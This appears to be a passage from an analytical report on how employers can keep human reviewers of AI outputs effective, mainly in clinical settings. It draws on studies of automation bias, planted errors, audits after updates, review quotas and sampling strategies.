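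Parsons and Rodman also write that a doctor really owns a decision only if the doctor still reasons about it and has a stake in the outcome. Many workplaces would fail this condition. Someone who approves an AI's treatment plans too quickly to think about them has a stake in the outcome but isn't reasoning about the decision, which is the position Elish describes.

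## What keeps a human checker effective?

Employers can try to make people think about what they approve by changing what the screen shows or by changing the rest of the job. Most of the evidence is about changes to the screen, and it comes from experiments in which nobody had patients waiting or a quota to meet.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who record their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer can't anchor on that answer when they first judge the case, though it may still influence them afterwards. Breast screening in Germany already works this way for the alerts that appear after a radiologist clears a scan that the AI rated suspicious.

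Experiments have produced mixed results on how much it helps to judge a case before seeing the AI's opinion. The veterinary radiologists who judged first agreed with the AI less often, but the radiologists in Milan followed wrong AI ratings almost as often in either order. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, gave clinicians a customised chatbot that combined its view of a case with theirs and added critiques. Compared with clinicians using conventional resources, those who got the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 percentage points higher, and those who gave their own first scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between these two groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). The scores are averages over all cases, so they could hide a benefit of judging first when the AI was wrong.

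In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. In 48 decisions, the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. The doctors gave up the right answer in 17 of them.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's output keeps people in practice and leaves a record of where they and the AI disagree, even if it gives limited protection against bad advice. Patients may also prefer it. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people read about imaginary consultations, and their aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor formed a view first.

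In the 12-hospital American study, AI drafts saved radiologists 29 seconds per X-ray, so spending half a minute recording their own findings before seeing the draft would use up the saving.

### Citations, heatmaps and confidence scores

If an AI shows the evidence for its answer, a checker may be able to see where it went wrong. Chanda and colleagues tested CORA, a system that cited sources such as textbooks and clinical guidelines. Doctors rated whether each source supported CORA's answer before giving their final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the citations also made some wrong answers more persuasive.

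| Doctor's view of the citations | Switched to CORA's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their own answer when it was right and CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the questions in the two rows may have differed in other ways. The last column is also based on only 48 decisions.

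Trusting an answer with apparent support was usually sensible. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw a supporting citation, and on 65.8% of the others. The doctors would have done better to trust it more. The paper's counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). When it was wrong, the doctors finished with the right answer in 31 of 92 decisions (34%). When it was right, they finished with a wrong answer in 67 of 644 (about 10%), mostly because they stuck to their own mistakes.

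Visual explanations may not protect people from biased AI advice either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm. The radiologists in Milan did better with heatmaps, but the design of that experiment leaves it uncertain whether the heatmaps were the reason.

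A confidence score is useful only if it tends to be low when the AI is wrong. Low scores beside some of the AI's marks may have helped British mammogram readers dismiss its false alarms. But a tumour the AI overlooks has no mark, and so no low score to make the reader suspicious.

### Asking for reasons

Having to write down a reason might make people look at the evidence, or notice that they have no reason. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that doctors look systematically for signs that contradict the AI's advice and pause when the advice conflicts with the patient's condition. The paper does not test either measure.

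The ratings in Chanda and colleagues' experiment were a mild version of this remedy, because doctors had to examine each source before giving a final answer. But when they thought a source supported a wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions. The experiment had no comparison group, so they might have done even worse without the ratings.

Checkers' reasons for their decisions may be more useful to whoever reviews those decisions later. Cîrlig and colleagues asked radiology residents why they had changed a classification after seeing the AI's output. Some said the AI had highlighted a finding they had missed, and about as many said they trusted it more than their first judgement. The first answer suggests that the resident looked again, while the second suggests that they deferred to the AI. But people may stop admitting that they deferred once a manager reads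 their answers.

Many workplaces ask for a reason only when someone overrules the AI, which makes agreeing easier. But if a note takes 20 seconds, writing one for each of 200 outputs a day would take more than an hour. Asking for a reason for one approval in ten, chosen at random, would take less than seven minutes a day and still make habitual, unthinking approval harder to hide.

### Planted errors with feedback

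Airport X-ray software can insert an image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag, then show the screener whether they spotted it. An employer could do the same with an AI's output, for instance by putting a wrong drug name in a draft message. Airports have used this method for years, but an AI's mistakes are more varied than the weapons screeners look for.

An employer can make errors less rare for a checker by planting some. If an AI errs in 1% of 10,000 outputs and the employer adds another 200 wrong ones, about 3% of what the checker sees is wrong. Planted errors also let the employer measure the checker's catch rate. A checker who catches 40 of 100 planted errors probably has a true catch rate between about 31% and 50% for errors of that kind. A test with crude mistakes will overstate how well people catch subtler ones, because large errors are easier to spot, as they were in the *EduPanel*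 experiment.

More frequent errors may also make checkers readier to object without making them better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. Suppose a checker goes from catching 5% of errors and spoiling 0.03% of correct outputs to catching 40% and spoiling 2%. If 1% of outputs are wrong, the checker will catch 35 more errors in every 10,000 outputs but spoil about 195 more correct ones. This change helps the employer only if a missed error does at least five or six times as much harm as a spoiled correct output.

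The employer also has to remove any planted error the checker misses before it reaches a patient or customer. Planting errors in surgery would be too dangerous, so simulations with deliberately wrong advice, which the sepsis paper recommends, are safer there.

### Regular work without the AI

Bainbridge wanted plant operators to run the process by hand for part of each shift. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, raised a similar problem in medicine at a conference Tanner reports on. "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable," he said. Part of his job is to work out which skills doctors need to keep.

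The colonoscopy research, in which some doctors kept doing examinations without AI, comes closest to a workplace test. Unaided detection fell in the Polish clinics but not in Yokohama. Neither study compared these doctors with doctors who always used AI, so it remains unclear whether the unaided work helped.

At the American veterans' hospitals, AI raised adenoma detection by about 4.2 percentage points. If doctors switched it off for one examination in 20, they would find adenomas in about 21 fewer people among 10,000 patients. Those 500 unaided examinations would also be too few to reveal a decline quickly. A hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations before a decline and 820 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting one as large as the Polish decline. Testing doctors on recorded examinations would be faster and would not deprive any patient of AI.

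Radiologists have an easier option, because they can read a scan unaided and then open the AI's findings. This gives them practice without depriving the patient of the AI's help.

### Time, authority and rewards

Limiting the number of reviews per day gives a checker more time for each case, but it can reduce the total number of errors caught. In the earlier example, 200 cases arrive each day, the AI gets six of them wrong, and one expert has 480 minutes. Two-minute reviews of every case catch 40% of the errors, or 2.4 a day. Six-minute reviews catch 80% of the errors in the cases reviewed, but the expert has time for only 80 cases. If the employer picks those 80 at random, they will contain about 2.4 errors, and the expert will catch about 1.9. The limit improves results only if the 80 cases include more than half of the day's errors, so the employer needs a good way of choosing them.

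Checkers also need time to use their authority to refuse. A checker with a quota of ten cases an hour has six minutes for each. If the checker disagrees with the AI on two of them, and each disagreement takes ten extra minutes, the ten cases take 80 minutes. An employer who wants checkers to raise disagreements has to set a quota that allows for the extra 20 minutes.

Some failures require stopping the system, which an individual checker can rarely do. HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?*, a forum post with extracts from an article in *The Lancet*, proposes community-owned bodies with authority to suspend harmful systems. It also proposes shifting liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the AI. Doctors would then have less legal reason to follow an unnecessary warning, though the hospital might press them to follow it.

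An employer that rewards checkers for catching errors also needs to penalize them for overriding correct outputs. Suppose a missed error does four times as much harm as a wrong override. The checker should then override the AI whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds 20%. A bonus of $4 for each correct override and a deduction of $1 for each wrong one give the checker the same threshold. A bonus alone would encourage the checker to override almost everything. The employer also has to find out independently which overrides were right. Alibaba did not do this when it redesigned its packing algorithm.

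### Auditing the AI after an update

Paola Clauser, quoted by Hall, advises each institution to test its AI regularly on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients, because radiologists may overlook a change in the AI after an update.

A hospital could test an update to the AI by running the old and new versions on stored scans from patients whose outcomes it already knows. If the new version misses 3% of the cancers that the old one found, a set of 100 such cancers has a 95% chance of including at least one that the new version misses, but a set of 30 has only a 60% chance. The hospital can't use stored scans to test an update to the X-ray machine, because the machine made them with its old settings. It would have to collect new scans and, until it knew those patients' outcomes, watch for sudden changes in how many scans the AI flags.

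*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends setting the pass mark before testing an update and keeping a way to return to the earlier version. It also warns that a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital or on one generation of equipment, so the manufacturer's own test isn't enough.

Such audits seem to be rare. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and there is seldom money to do it. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, adds that researchers still have to work out which results should trigger action and how to audit a system when outcomes arrive late.

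### What hospitals say they are doing

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reported in October 2026 that hospitals were introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. According to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026), Banner Health, an American hospital group, examines every AI tool before trainees can use it. These are statements of policy, and they may not change how doctors read scans.

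*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how a trust in Britain's National Health Service introduced AI that looks for fractures and studied the cases in which clinicians disagreed with it. The trust turned the problems it met into a checklist for future AI projects. It has since used the checklist on other systems but does not count that as independent validation.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil does not name the review, so readers can't easily check how the studies were chosen or what counted as formal.

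The article's claim that human oversight "vanishes" at launch goes further than this evidence. A study may end before routine monitoring begins, or not cover it. Doctors may also have kept checking individual results in all 12 places, even if nobody was responsible for noticing when the same mistake recurred.

Clinicians can stay involved in shaping an AI tool while it is being deployed. The review *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* describes RAPIDx AI, a multi-site trial that collected feedback from doctors and nurses during deployment and adapted the tool to each site. But only five of the 18 studies in the review reported using a formal framework for introducing the AI.

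### Fitting the screen, the training and the job together

Gaube and colleagues distinguish checking single outputs from what they call systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many outputs and changes the AI or the work around it. For example, a radiologist who corrects one AI-written report protects one patient, while someone who notices that radiologists keep making the same correction can have the developer retrain the system. They add a layer of compliance oversight, in which, for instance, a hospital officer uses patients' reports to require such retraining. They judge all three kinds of oversight by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe, so an employer can't meet their standard just by having a person present.

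*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) shows why the checker depends on those other layers. In its workshops, four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades.

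Checkers who look for typical mistakes need training based on the system's past errors, which someone has to collect. Those who concentrate on borderline grades need a screen that sorts answers by how close they are to a boundary. Both approaches leave some answers unread, so the employer has to make clear that this is part of the job and that checkers won't be blamed for errors in answers they were not supposed to read. A better screen would help little if a checker still had to approve all 82 answers in 20 minutes.

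The participants also wanted to contribute meaningfully and to discuss cases with colleagues. Faas and colleagues combined these requests with a theory of what makes work satisfying to produce 12 considerations for designing an oversight screen. They argue that bored or detached people will not stay attentive for long. This seems likely, but the researchers recorded what people wanted in the workshops and did not test whether the resulting designs would help people catch more errors. Some participants liked checking the answers that were easiest to grade, where a checker may be least useful.

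### Replacing the check with samples and hard cases

An employer can also stop asking people to approve everything. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that a nominal check is inadequate when clinicians can't reliably detect errors, lack time or face too many outputs. It suggests that auditing administrative tasks afterwards might be enough, but that diagnosis and treatment need stronger controls beforehand.

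Instead of skimming all 200 cases in 480 minutes, the expert in the earlier example could spend six minutes on each of the 60 that look hardest, and use the other two hours to redo 12 of the remaining 140 from scratch, chosen at random. If the hard cases contain four of the day's six errors, the expert will catch about 3.2 of them, compared with 2.4 by skimming. Redoing the random cases lets the expert estimate how many errors are getting through unchecked. At 12 a day, a month's sample of 240 should contain three or four errors. If it contains ten, the error rate among these cases has probably risen.

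Experts could also investigate incidents. Software tends to repeat its mistakes, so an expert who investigates one complaint about a wrongly denied claim may find hundreds of similar errors. Under the old arrangement, a reviewer who noticed the error might have corrected that claim and moved on.

This works only if the employer can tell which cases are hard. If the 60 cases contain fewer than half of the errors, skimming every case catches about as many errors or more. The harm from an unchecked error must also be small or reversible, because the sample usually reveals a problem after it has harmed some people. An insurer can correct a wrongly denied claim by paying it late, but not if the patient has already gone without treatment. Where nobody yet knows how often the AI is wrong, an employer could begin with full review and reduce it in stages, as Utah is doing with acne prescriptions.

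Finally, someone must have the authority to act on a bad sample. Vara's monitoring system does this automatically when it sends every scan back to radiologists. Returning every case to human review takes spare capacity. Reviewing all 200 cases at six minutes each would take 1,200 minutes a day, two and a half times what the expert has, so the employer must have other qualified people available or be prepared to let cases wait.
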